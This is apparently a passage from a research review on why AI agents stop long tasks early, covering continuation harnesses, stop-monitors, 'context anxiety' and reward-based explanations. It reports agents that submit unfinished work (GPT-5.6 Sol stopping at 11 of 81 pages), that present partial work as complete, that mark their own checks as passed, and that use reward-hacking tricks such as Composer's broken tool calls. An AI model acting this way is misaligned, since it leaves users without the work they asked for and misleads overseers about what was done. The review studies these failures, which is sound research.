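o1 improved only at writing the required code, where its score rose from 19.5% to 43.3%. Its score for running that code successfully went from 5.7% to 4.5%, and its score for matching the papers' results stayed at zero. On three of the papers, the best attempts by people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs scored 20.4% for running the code and 8.9% for matching the results. So o1 had been stopping when it could still have written much more of the code, but there's no sign that it could have done the hardest parts by continuing.

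### Adding an exit

Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) made the opposite change in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*. Their agents worked in simulated environments described in text, and each run originally continued until the agent completed the task or reached a step limit. The researchers added an instruction that let the agent exit when it judged that it should.

With the added instruction, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters solved 31.3% of 134 household tasks, down from 58.2%, a net loss of 36 tasks. Its average run shortened from 25.9 steps to 17.4. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters fell from 76.1% to 61.2%. Nothing in the experiment rewarded short runs, so the models either misjudged their progress or had learned in training to stop readily. The instruction may also have suggested that quitting was expected.

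The researchers wanted to save steps and did so in most settings, often cutting useless steps by half or more. They also tried asking the same model, after every step, whether the agent should stop. On the household tasks, this lowered success far less than the exit instruction did, and the Mistral model still solved 57.5%. But on a set of navigation tasks, the same kind of check lowered a smaller Llama model's success rate from 41.1% to 16.1%, while the exit instruction did not reduce it. Asking separately whether to stop is therefore not reliably better than letting the agent decide.

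### Newer agents made to continue

*LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest repetition with recent models. Its 112 programming tasks come from university courses, open-source projects and series of research papers, and contain more than 5,300 separately tested parts. The researchers scored each agent with and without an outer loop that continued the work after the first run.

With the loop, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code solved 28 tasks instead of 19, and GPT-5.5 in Codex solved 24 instead of 16. Weaker models gained less. Claude Sonnet 4 solved eight instead of five, and Qwen2.5-72B solved none either way. Continuing seems to help most when the model can already do much of the work. The totals include all first runs, whatever ended them, so they better measure how much continuing helps than how much a model loses by choosing to stop.

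In *RHO* (2026), coding agents wrote programs to control simulated robots. They had unlimited turns but still submitted their work early, with scores between 13% and 30%. A single Codex run succeeded in 30.0% of trials, compared with 70.0% for a system that repeatedly revised its programs. That system also kept the better versions, so some of the gain may come from having many attempts.

Liu and colleagues describe a gentler check on the decision to stop. In one long documentation task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a final answer with 11 of 81 pages complete and 90% of its permitted tool calls unused. The harness replied with a neutral request for confirmation, and the model submitted again without doing more work.

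On 50 finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 18% of the time in the benchmark's own harness and 84% of the time in Codex. It was free to stop in both, yet unsuccessful final answers fell from 38 to eight. The cause is unclear, because the switch also changed how the model called tools and how the harness managed its context. OpenAI makes both the model and Codex, and the model may have learned to work in a similar harness during training. Still, the model was evidently capable of most of the tasks it had failed in the benchmark's harness.

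### Feature lists and a second agent

Developers have built such checks into their harnesses. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a first agent that sets up the project and a second that does the coding over many sessions. The first agent expands the user's request into a list of features. According to a summary by ZenML, the list for a copy of the claude.ai website had more than 200 features, each with test steps and the status "passes: false". An agent looking over a half-built project can then see from the list what is missing.

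The coding agent itself decides when a feature passes, after testing it the way a user would. Seven Mental, a Chinese-language site, says in its notes on the post that the agent may change only the status and may not delete or reword a test. Anthropic chose a structured data format for the list because the model was less likely to tamper with it than with ordinary text. The list makes it hard for the agent to forget the scope of the job, but doesn't stop it from marking an item as passed too early.

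In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness with a separate evaluator. A planning agent wrote the specification, and a second agent built one feature at a time. Before each stage, the builder and the evaluator agreed on criteria for "done", in one case 27 of them for a game's level editor. The evaluator then clicked through the running program and sent the work back if it failed any of several measures.

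The engineer who built this harness gave it and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a game-making program, with both using Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked right, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced playable games, at more than 20 times the cost. This was one comparison, judged by the same engineer, and the harness also worked from a much more ambitious specification, which its planner had provided.

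The evaluator needed several rounds of correction before it was useful. At first, it found real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially. With Opus 4.6, the engineer reduced the evaluator to a single check at the end and found it unnecessary for tasks the model could do well alone. It still helped with tasks at the edge of the model's ability.

### Restart loops and goal commands

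A restart loop, often called a Ralph loop, is a cruder method in which a script restarts the agent whenever it stops. Each new session gets the original request and the project as the last session left it. Nothing checks whether the task is complete, so the loop runs until it reaches a limit on sessions or spending.

One AI company compared five harnesses, including its own, on eight long tasks, using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A restart loop beat a single session on every task. The company's harness, which uses independent testers and can revise its plan, had the best average rank. It won five tasks to the loop's three and cost less than half as much. The company was testing its own design, and two of the tasks were also its own. Average ranks don't show how large the differences were, and the count of wins used each method's best run.

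That bias is less likely to affect the restart loop's result, because the company had no stake in the loop. But the loop also got many more sessions. Its score on one task, rewriting the version-control program Git in another language, rose from 0.16 after the first session to 0.27 after the 36th, with setbacks in between. A loop with a fixed checklist did worse than the plain loop on every task from outside the company. The company blames an outdated plan and agents that marked their own items as done, which is also a risk with Anthropic's feature lists.

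By mid-May 2026, both Codex and Claude Code had a built-in command, `/goal`, that keeps the agent working toward a stated condition. They differ in what decides whether the condition is met. Willison noted when the command appeared that Codex keeps going until it judges the goal complete or has spent its token budget. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* says that Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition". The model doing the work therefore still decides whether the goal is complete, but it has to do more before it can stop. According to *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (2026), the prompt tells it to turn the goal into a checklist and match each requirement to evidence, and warns that passing tests may not be enough.

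In Claude Code, a second model decides whether the working agent can stop, as Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains. After each turn, this small, fast model reads the goal condition and the conversation, then classifies the goal as met, not yet met or impossible. If the goal is not yet met, the agent gets the reason and starts another turn. The second model can't open files or run commands, so it sees only what the working agent has put in the conversation. It could therefore accept a false report if nothing in the transcript contradicts it.

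| Method | Who judges completion | Evidence used |
|---|---|---|
| Feature list | The coding agent, one item at a time | Its own tests |
| Separate evaluator | A second agent | The running program |
| Restart loop | No one | None |
| Codex goal | The working agent | Its own checklist and evidence |
| Claude Code goal | A small second model | The conversation |

Keeping the agent running doesn't ensure that it does the intended work. In *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports that an agent run with Codex's /goal command tended not to read the whole codebase, even when explicitly told to. The company therefore built a tool that records which lines the agent has read. It also asks Codex to look for ways a future model could meet a goal lazily, and to close those gaps before the run begins.

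### Runs that are better stopped

Some runs will fail however long they last, and continuing them wastes money and energy. In *AgentStop*, Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) measured this on a laptop. A Qwen3 coding model failed 406 of 500 programming tasks, and its failed runs used on average about twice as much energy as its successful ones. No run longer than 60 steps produced a correct answer.

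AgentStop predicts failure from signs such as the probability the model gave to the words it wrote, and ends runs that seem likely to fail. The predictions are only moderately good, but on the coding tasks, stopping at the fifth step could cut wasted energy by 18% to 19% while losing less than 5% of the successes, or fewer than five tasks. On two sets of questions that required web searches, the saving was 20% to 25%, with a similar loss of successes. With a much smaller model, the predictions were no better than chance.

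Stopping too eagerly made the waste worse, because a run that would have succeeded becomes a failure and all the energy already spent on it is lost. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, express the same trade-off as a rule. Let $g$ be the share of running costs that stopping avoids, $m$ the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running costs, and $r$ the share of successes lost. Stopping lowers the cost of each solved task only if

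$$g > m + r$$

StopLoss uses small language models that read an agent's three most recent steps, first at step 5 and then at every third step. Liang and colleagues replayed finished runs to see what it would have stopped. The counts below follow from their published percentages:

| Tasks and agent | Successes lost | Failures stopped | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 of 306 | 6 of 119 | −4.5% |
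| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 326 | 0 of 99 | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 of 144 | 30 of 69 | −24.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 107 | 21 of 106 | −30.6% |

The cost per solved task can be misleading, as the third row shows. StopLoss ended more runs that would have succeeded than runs that would have failed, yet it still lowered that figure because it cut running costs by about 45% and successes by only 28%. That might suit someone with thousands of interchangeable tasks, but someone who needed those particular 40 tasks done would be better off letting the agent continue. The last row shows a larger saving with far fewer lost successes.

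Large models were expensive to use as monitors. On SWE-bench Verified, the checks by GPT-5.6 Sol cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 for running all the tasks to the end. The small models' checks cost $0.44. Separate evaluators have the same problem if they run often on cheap tasks.

Too much persistence can also spoil finished work. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares command-line agents trained with horizons from 4K to 16K. The longest horizon helped on tasks that required recovery from errors but hurt on some easier ones. On one task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts. The 16K agent succeeded in three of eight, and its runs were nearly twice as long. That difference could be due to chance, but in failed runs on another task, the 16K agent often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem and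 broke the script while trying to fix it.

The best policy therefore depends on how likely more work is to help and how much a solved task is worth. An agent that ends a hopeless run and says so may be doing what its user would want, which is different from submitting 11 pages out of 81, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

### Able to continue, but why did it stop?

An agent that does more useful work when it can't stop was evidently able to do that work. But this doesn't show why it stopped, because preventing it from stopping would help whether it had learned to save effort, wrongly believed it was done, or misread its instructions. For example, the PaperBench models' claim that they had been asked for a partial reproduction could have been an honest misreading or an excuse, and they would do more work in either case if they couldn't stop.

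Anthropic's evaluator provides some evidence that agents stop early because they misjudge the work. It approved flawed programs even though it had no building work to avoid. Saving effort might still explain its superficial testing.

The request for confirmation sent to GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to interpret, because a model would confirm its answer if it believed the job was complete or if it had a habit of ending runs. Sending different messages to two copies of the agent could help separate these causes. One copy could receive a reminder that most of its allowance was unused, and the other a list of the 70 missing pages. If only the list restarted the work, the agent had probably lost track of what remained, but if the reminder was enough, it had probably known there was more to do.

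*Polished but Unresolved* (2026) identifies an internal state near the final submission, called "late-stage pressure", that pushes the model toward finishing instead of checking further or using its tools. Detecting and reducing this state before submission improved results across benchmarks. Because the method changes the state instead of only observing it, the improvement suggests that the state contributes to poor submissions. "Pressure" is the researchers' label, though, and the state could reflect a mistaken belief that the work is done, a habit learned from text, or a preference rewarded in training.

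## Context limits and pretraining as causes of early stopping

An agent may also rush to finish because it appears to be running out of room in its context window. Cognition's engineers noticed this when they rebuilt their coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. As the model neared the end of its context window, it began summarizing its progress and became quicker to settle on fixes and end tasks. The engineers called this behavior "context anxiety", though the term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

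Nolan (2025) reports in *'I think you're testing me'* that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished while it still had ample context left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and Cognition found it "very precise about these wrong estimates".

To remedy this, Cognition turned on a trial version of the model with a window of 1 million tokens but let it use only 200,000, and the shortcuts stopped. The usable space was no larger than in the ordinary version, so the difference must have come from how much space the model appeared to have. This counts against the idea that long text alone had degraded the model's work, since the text could grow just as long as before. However, Cognition published no counts of unfinished tasks with and without the remedy, and the trial version may have differed in other ways.

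This is compatible with Anthropic's use of context tracking to limit laziness in Claude Haiku 4.5. An agent can plan around its remaining context if it knows how much is left, but it may stop unnecessarily if it gets the figure wrong.

### Context resets and the disagreement over Opus 4.5

Anthropic's engineers saw the same behavior in long coding runs and found that compaction wasn't enough to fix it in Sonnet 4.5. They switched to context resets, which clear the window completely and start a fresh agent with a written handoff describing the state of the work and the next steps. Compaction doesn't give the agent a fresh start, and Anthropic says that context anxiety can persist after it. Resets make the harness slower and more complicated, and the fresh agent knows only what is in the handoff.

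It's a little surprising that compaction didn't help more, because it frees up space. Perhaps the window filled again. Or the model may have been responding to signs of a long job as well as to the space left, and a summary of many hours' work still contains those signs.

With Opus 4.5, Anthropic's engineer dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction, because the model had "largely removed that behavior on its own". Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the stronger claim that, with Opus 4.5 in the same harness, the behavior "was gone" and the resets had become "dead weight".

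Greenblatt's experience was quite different. Given a big task, Opus 4.5 often stopped right before running out of context.

Both accounts could be accurate, because the set-ups differed so much. Anthropic's harness had a separate evaluator. An agent that stopped too soon ended only one stage, and the harness would have treated the result as an ordinary failed check. Greenblatt's tasks were larger and more loosely defined, so an agent had more room to decide it had done enough.

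The two sides may also have been looking for different things. Sonnet 4.5 visibly hurried, while Greenblatt reports that Opus 4.5 tended to present its partial work as complete, which someone watching for haste could easily miss. "Gone" may also be relative to Sonnet 4.5. Neither Anthropic nor Greenblatt has published a count.

Running Opus 4.5 on the same tasks with context windows of several sizes could settle much of this. The context limit would be the cause if the agent stopped later with larger windows, but not if it stopped after about the same amount of work each time.

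Greenblatt's experience with Opus 4.6 comes closest to that test. Anthropic announced a 1-million-token window for the model at the standard price in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. With the larger window, Greenblatt seldom saw the agent stop just before the limit, but it still often stopped for poor reasons long before reaching it. The model and the window changed together, so the improvement could have come from either. The context limit doesn't explain the remaining stops, unless the model had learned when to stop from training runs with much shorter windows.

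### Giving up on a solvable puzzle

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) was the first systematic study of context anxiety. It credits Cognition with the term but uses it more broadly, to describe cases where a model expresses concern about its token limit despite having enough tokens to do the task. The study gave six models the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with $n$ disks needs $2^n - 1$ moves, so the largest puzzle, with 12 disks, needs 4,095. At about ten tokens per move, writing out the solution would take about 41,000 tokens, which is below the models' typical limits of 60,000 to 128,000.

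A panel of language models checked the reasoning for statements such as "exceeds my capacity" or "beyond my context window". The researchers classified a failure as anxiety-driven if the model abandoned the puzzle with such a statement, and as a lack of ability if it tried and got the puzzle wrong.

| Model | Share of failures counted as anxiety-driven |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
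| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model that gave the phenomenon its name, is near the bottom, while the older Sonnet 3.7 is at the top. Cognition had described Sonnet 4.5 as the first model aware of its own context window, so a model evidently doesn't need that awareness to abandon a task as too long. Some of these failures may have little to do with context limits. A model that had learned to avoid writing thousands of nearly identical moves might also say the task is too long, and the judges also counted phrases such as "too complex to solve completely".

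Igbinedion and colleagues attribute the problem to bad token estimates. When a model expressed this worry, it overestimated the tokens its answer needed by about 24%, and when it didn't, it underestimated them by 19%. But they asked for the estimate after the answer, so the figures can't show that a bad estimate made the model quit. Among puzzles with the same number of disks, and after adjusting for differences between models, attempts that expressed the worry were 15 percentage points less accurate. Correct answers that expressed it were also 54% longer, so the models don't seem to have been saving effort.

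The most useful evidence about origins comes from fine-tuning. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, on correct reasoning without such worries, using puzzles with even numbers of disks. On five-disk puzzles, which it had not trained on, the rate of detected anxiety fell from 28% to 12% and the number solved rose from 23 to 25 out of 30. A second copy, trained on correct solutions that were not filtered for worries, solved only 14.

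Each figure rests on 30 puzzles, but a drop from 23 to 14 is hard to dismiss. Neither copy was trained with reward, so imitation alone can weaken the habit. Examples that express worry may do harm even when their answers are right. A developer who trains a new model on an older model's successful runs could pass on the older model's reasons for stopping.

### Newer models near the limit

In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) studied four models released well after Opus 4.5. At NVIDIA, they gave the models a tool for compacting their own history, a usage indicator, and a warning when the context was nearly full. The tasks were document research and machine-learning competitions, with context limits from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens.

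At a context limit of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly acknowledged the first warning and returned an answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted their history and continued. Across all limits, Opus 5.5 used the compaction tool in 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the other models.

So wrapping up under pressure didn't disappear with Opus 4.5. An agent that answers after a warning may already have found what it needed, so its answer isn't necessarily premature. Devoto and colleagues don't say how many of these answers were wrong, but they report that at small limits Opus 5.5 scored worse with the tool than when the harness compacted its history automatically, as one would expect if some of the answers came too soon.

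Opus 5.5 could use the tool, but the instructions told the models to consider compacting only once the window was 85% full. When the researchers removed that line, Opus 5.5 compacted regularly and very early, at a median of 16% of a 128,000-token limit. Kimi K3's first compaction at that limit moved from about 84% to 29%. Devoto and colleagues call this early compaction "context anxiety" too, although it keeps the run going instead of ending it. Inferring a fixed trait from one harness is risky, because a single line of instruction changed how the models dealt with limited space.

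Losing information from the context is different from approaching the limit, and it can make runs longer. In one of the reinforcement-learning campaigns described in *T1* (2026), a settings error made 98.3% of full summaries fail, so agents continued with only a short fragment of their history. They repeated work, the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs hit their time limits. Agents that forget their progress apparently tend to start again, though forgetting a requirement could still make an agent finish too soon.

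Agents can also be too optimistic about their remaining resources. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) asked five frontier agents to predict, as they worked, how much more of their budget a task would take. The agents consistently underestimated this and kept using their budget on tasks they were unlikely to complete. This is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to quit when resources run low. Together with the Hanoi estimates, it suggests that models misjudge their resources in both directions, and that the task and the harness influence which error they make.

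### How reward could produce the same effect

Even if the context limit triggers an early stop, the agent may have learned that response from reward. Suppose developers train an agent in a harness that ends the run without reward when the context overflows. Under the earlier overflow calculation, an agent that can earn partial credit does better to submit its work before the window fills. Training would reinforce runs that did so, and the agent would learn to wrap up when space appeared short. The habit might persist in a harness with compaction, even though the agent would no longer lose its work to overflow.

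Greenblatt has suggested that much of Opus 4.5's training may have used harnesses without compaction. Anthropic hasn't published enough about the training to check this. Cognition's trick fits the suggestion well, because a model that had learned to respond to the context space it appeared to have would be less likely to stop early when that space appeared to grow. Devoto and colleagues similarly guess that early compaction may stem from Kimi K3's training, which penalized overly long runs, but they didn't test the connection.

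A model that summarizes and hurries near its context limit could have learned to do so from pretraining text, since people do the same near a word limit or the end of an exam. If a larger context window stops the behavior, that would identify what triggers it but not where the model learned it.

Stopping before compaction might serve the user if compaction would lose details the agent needs. Greenblatt allows for this but points out that the agent should then say so. A message such as "it's better to stop here than to lose the details" would be honest. If the agent instead claims that the work is complete, that claim needs another explanation, such as a mistaken belief or a reward for sounding finished.

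A developer could separate these possibilities by training two copies of an agent on the same tasks, one in a harness that fails the run when the context overflows and one in a harness that compacts the context instead. If only the first copy later hurried near the context limit, reward would be the cause. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

### What text teaches about endings

Models may learn to stop early from pretraining documents, which all end and are mostly short. Stories reach a conclusion, and tutorials close with a working program and a summary. People who give up halfway through a project are less likely to write it up. Detailed records of one worker doing a job over several days, with every command and its output, must be very rare. After a long stretch of work and a successful build, a model is therefore likely to write a closing summary, whether or not the work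 is done. One reader of Greenblatt's observations called this "narrative completion" and thought it explained much of the behavior.

Pretraining text also records how long tasks take people. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agents that could check their tokens, external compute budget and remaining time at any point. Both finished having spent less than half of their budget for model calls. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The other ruled out six approaches within its first 14 hours and never revised its solution after that, although it had 110 hours left. Neither agent was short of resources, so context anxiety in the narrow sense can't explain these cases.

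The suggested cause of the early stopping is that the agents didn't recognize how much they could do in an hour. A person can do little to a paper in seven hours, but an agent could read and edit it hundreds of times. An agent that learned from human writing how long work takes would make this mistake. The explanation is attractive, but it rests on two runs, and the agents may have simply quit.

Older research gives some evidence that models learn from their training text when to stop. A language model ends its output by producing a special marker, which has some probability at every point. An agent's run ends when the model produces that marker after a message with no tool call.

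In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne worked out the single most probable output of an English-to-German translation model for each sentence in a standard test. For more than half of the sentences, it was no translation at all, just the end marker. The arithmetic makes this less strange than it sounds. If a model gives each of 20 words a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of

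$$0.7^{20} \approx 0.0008$$

An empty output with a probability of 0.001 beats it, because every additional word lowers the total.

In 2020, Xing Shi, Yijun Xiao and Kevin Knight traced the preference for empty translations partly to label smoothing, a training technique that stops a model from becoming fully confident in any word, and partly to the use of the same end marker for sentences of every length. Bryan Eikema and Wilker Aziz argued that year that a model's single most probable output has such a low probability that it is close to arbitrary. In the example, a model that picks each word according to its probability would return an empty translation only once in a thousand tries. Language models usually produce text this way, so the empty translations are weak evidence about why agents stop.

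In 2020, Benjamin Newman and colleagues studied how learning to predict the end of a sequence affects a model. They trained small networks, some with an end marker and some without, on tasks such as closing brackets, then made all of them continue to the correct length. The networks trained without the marker handled sequences ten times longer than any in training. Those trained with it did much worse, partly because they had learned to track their position in the sequence even when the task didn't require it. Learning where short examples end can apparently impair performance on longer ones, at least in networks far smaller than today's.

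*LongWriter* (2024), which is closer to current practice, traced a limit on output length to fine-tuning examples. Yushi Bai and colleagues noticed that models able to read 100,000 tokens struggled to write more than about 2,000 words. When they fine-tuned a model on examples with different maximum lengths, its longest outputs rose and fell with the maximum. Adding only 6,000 longer examples, of 2,000 to 32,000 words, raised the limit above 10,000 words.

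Reinforcement learning after pretraining can also make a model's outputs much longer. *LongWriter-Zero*, from 2025, used it to train a pretrained model to write very long texts without any long examples. The same year, DeepSeek reported that its R1-Zero model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during reinforcement learning, though the reward covered only accuracy and format.

All of this concerns the length of a single output, but an agent's run may contain hundreds of short messages, each well below the model's output limit. For agents, the equivalent of LongWriter's short examples would be a fine-tuning set in which jobs end after a few dozen turns, or in which unfinished runs end with convincing reports, as many unfinished runs in *Terminal-World* probably did. Nobody seems to have varied the length of the runs in a fine-tuning set and then measured early stopping.

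### Did GPT-4 slow down in December?

The best-known claim that a model inherited its work habits from people came from the complaints about lazy coding in late 2023. Users wondered whether ChatGPT, which receives the current date in hidden instructions, had learned that people work less in December. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the idea unproven at the time.

The developer Rob Lynch tested whether GPT-4 Turbo writes shorter answers when its instructions say it is December. He gave it the same coding task 477 times with instructions saying the month was May and 477 times with instructions saying it was December. The answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 5%. By a standard statistical test, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was less than one in four million.

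Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that answer lengths don't follow the bell curve the test assumes. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that he used a more suitable test and found no significant difference. His statistical objection is weaker than it looks, because averages of 477 answers roughly follow a bell curve even when individual lengths don't. The failure to reproduce the result matters more. But Lynch's figures imply a gap of about a third of a standard deviation, and a repeat would need around 140 answers per month to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so a smaller one could easily have missed a real effect.

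A bigger weakness is that Lynch compared only two dates on one task. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, have since shown that changing the date in the hidden instructions alters many answers for no evident reason. They gave six open models prompts that differed only in the date, which was chosen at random from 2024 to 2026. The length of an individual answer changed by 5% to 27% on average from one date to another, depending on the model. Such changes can cancel out over many questions but may not with a single prompt, so Lynch's gap could be real and still be unrelated to holidays.

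*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with every date in 2024. Accuracy varied with the date, but not in a consistent pattern. Across 27 combinations of model and test, the median correlation between accuracy and the time of year was 0.02, which is close to zero. This makes a general winter decline unlikely. However, the researchers measured accuracy instead of response length and did not test GPT-4 Turbo. They also looked for a steady trend, so they could have missed a dip confined to December.

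The timing of the complaints doesn't support the hypothesis either. Fortune (2024) was still covering the problem in February, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT should now be much less lazy. If the date had caused the problem, the model should have recovered on its own in January. A proper test would measure how much of each task the model completed, across many tasks, all twelve months and several years.

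### What each origin predicts

The possible origins lead to different expectations, at least in their pure forms:

| Observation | Inherited from text | Response to limited space | Learned from reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, given a half-finished run to continue | Already tends to write a closing message | Does so mainly when the window looks nearly full | Shows no special tendency |
| Checkpoints during reinforcement learning | Early stopping is there from the start | It follows the remaining space at every checkpoint | It grows as training proceeds |
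| Larger window, same task | Little change | Later or fewer stops | Depends on the run lengths and limits in training |
| Training with a grader that sees everything | Early stopping appears at first, then fades | It remains if the agent still misjudges its space | It never develops, unless length costs more than the missing work |

Researchers could test whether early stopping comes from pretraining by studying a base model, which has had no other training. A base model may not work reliably as an agent, but researchers could show it the first half of a run and compare the probabilities it assigns to a closing message and to another tool call. No public study seems to have done this for long tasks. The result would also be harder to interpret than it would have been a few years ago, because recent pretraining text probably includes transcripts and reports written by earlier agents. A base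 model could pick up the habit from that text even if the earlier agents had learned it from reward.

The available evidence about checkpoints is mixed. Length penalties made small models stop reasoning sooner, whereas R1-Zero's answers grew longer under a reward for accuracy. *StartLux-Decision* began with models that often failed to stop at all. Reward can therefore strongly affect when a model stops, but these results don't show whether it made any frontier agent stop earlier or later. Nobody has published counts of early stops at successive checkpoints of a frontier agent.

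Larger windows have been tested the most, though mostly informally. Cognition changed the apparent window and saw the behavior go away. Greenblatt changed the model and the window at the same time. Devoto and colleagues measured what models did after a warning but did not count unfinished work.

The prediction about graders applies only to those used in training. Many benchmarks inspect the whole result, but that can't undo a habit the model has already learned. Even if the training grader checks everything, a drop in early stopping by the end of training wouldn't show where the habit came from, because rewarding complete work could also remove a habit learned from pretraining text. To find the origin, researchers would have to train two copies of the same pretrained model, one with a grader that checks the whole result and one with a grader that checks only part of it, and count early stops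 from the first checkpoint onward.

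## Whether the classical and language-model cases share an incentive

Nobody has traced early stopping in a frontier agent to its origin, but we can compare individual cases with their nearest classical counterparts. The table covers whether ending or stalling raised the recorded reward, whether the behavior arose through that reward, whether it changed with the incentive, and whether it depended on what a grader believed. Each classical case comes just before its language-model counterpart, except in the last row, which has no classical counterpart.

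| Case | Raised the reward? | Arose through that reward? | Changed with the incentive? | Needs a grader's belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris pause | Probably, slightly | Yes, by search during play | Not tested | No |
| Composer's broken tool calls | Yes, by avoiding a penalty | Probably, in training | Yes, according to Cursor | No |
| Wolf hitting a rock | Yes, for a poor hunter | Apparently | Not tested, but longer training cured it | No |
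| Agent quitting under a length penalty | Only if failures also pay for length | Not shown for long tasks | Tested only on short answers | No |
| GenProg's empty lists | Yes | Yes, by evolution | Not reported | No |
| Agent stopping once the checked part passes | Yes, if extra work costs reward | Not shown for frontier agents | Weak tests became rarer in MONA | No |
| False completion report | Only if the grader credits it | Unknown | Suggestive tests on o3 | Yes |

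### Keeping a bad result off the record

The Tetris pause and Composer's broken tool calls are the closest match. Losing would have ended the Tetris program's progress, a bad reply would have lowered Composer's reward, and each system found a way to keep the bad result from being recorded. Jackson and colleagues warn that models will find any "easy way to forestall a bad reward", which describes both cases well.

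Pausing kept a game from ending, while a broken tool call had the opposite effect by getting the run discarded. In both cases, a gap in the scoring let the agent fail without a penalty. Neither behavior requires the agent to have a general preference for ending or continuing.

Language-model training may have an even closer parallel to the pause. Some developers exclude any run that exceeds the length limit from training, so a failing run escapes its penalty if it goes on long enough. Du and colleagues found that outputs grew too quickly under this rule. The model could have learned to stall, or outputs could have grown because long, promising attempts no longer lost reward. Cursor keeps overlong runs when it trains Composer 2.

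### When leaving early pays

The wolf lost points for every second of a failed chase. A language model has the same reason to quit only if its failed runs also lose reward for length, as they can under the Kimi reward. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) warns that penalizing failed runs for length could make reward hacking worse.

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) describes a deliberate step cost. Wrong answers incur a penalty that grows with their length, so that the model doesn't waste tokens on problems it can't solve. The developer wanted the model to give up on these problems, even though a user might call it lazy. But the penalty also falls on wrong answers to problems that the model could have solved with more work.

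Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a penalty for every step may make a model end its response prematurely, but they don't test this. Their main result is that a penalty given only once, at the end, encourages longer responses.

They analyze proximal policy optimization, a common training algorithm. A setting called $\lambda$ controls how far back the credit or blame for the final result spreads. At the usual value of 0.95, most of it falls on the last few dozen tokens, and the algorithm then averages over the whole response. For a long response of $T$ tokens, the average loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is roughly proportional to

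$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

Here $R$ is the final reward minus the reward the algorithm had predicted. If $R$ is −0.5, this comes to 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000, so a long failure counts as less bad than a short one.

Fatemi and colleagues trained a small model on four olympiad problems that it consistently failed, so every response earned −0.5. The loss fell as the responses grew longer. They argue that this isn't reward hacking, and the longer responses earned no extra reward. The lengthening is still a termination bias, because it comes from the sign of the reward. The wolf learned to end the episode early because it was penalized every second, whereas this model was penalized only once per response and had reason to keep going.

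Rewarding short failures doesn't reliably produce them, so a developer evidently can't predict the outcome from the reward formula alone. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compares a length reward given only for correct answers with one given for all answers. Including wrong answers led to longer outputs and lower accuracy. The paper suggests this happened because short wrong answers and long correct ones then earned similar rewards, which weakened the pressure to shorten correct answers. Yuan and colleagues saw outputs collapse under the Kimi reward, but they used logic puzzles and a different formula.

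A more direct comparison tests language models on the classical games. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts the small grid games of AI Safety Gridworlds into text. Each game has a visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Without any training on the games, frontier models earned a high visible reward in several of them but did badly on the hidden measure. Reinforcement learning didn't correct this in smaller models. They were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before trying the safe one. More training corrected the wolf's behavior, but these models kept to their strategy even when the researchers prompted them to explore.

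The paper concludes that the same mechanism, optimizing an imperfect stand-in for the real goal, underlies reward hacking in deployed systems. This general claim is probably right, but it covers almost every exploit, so it can't explain what caused a particular early stop. The paper also lists transfer to coding agents as not yet demonstrated.

### Where the likeness ends

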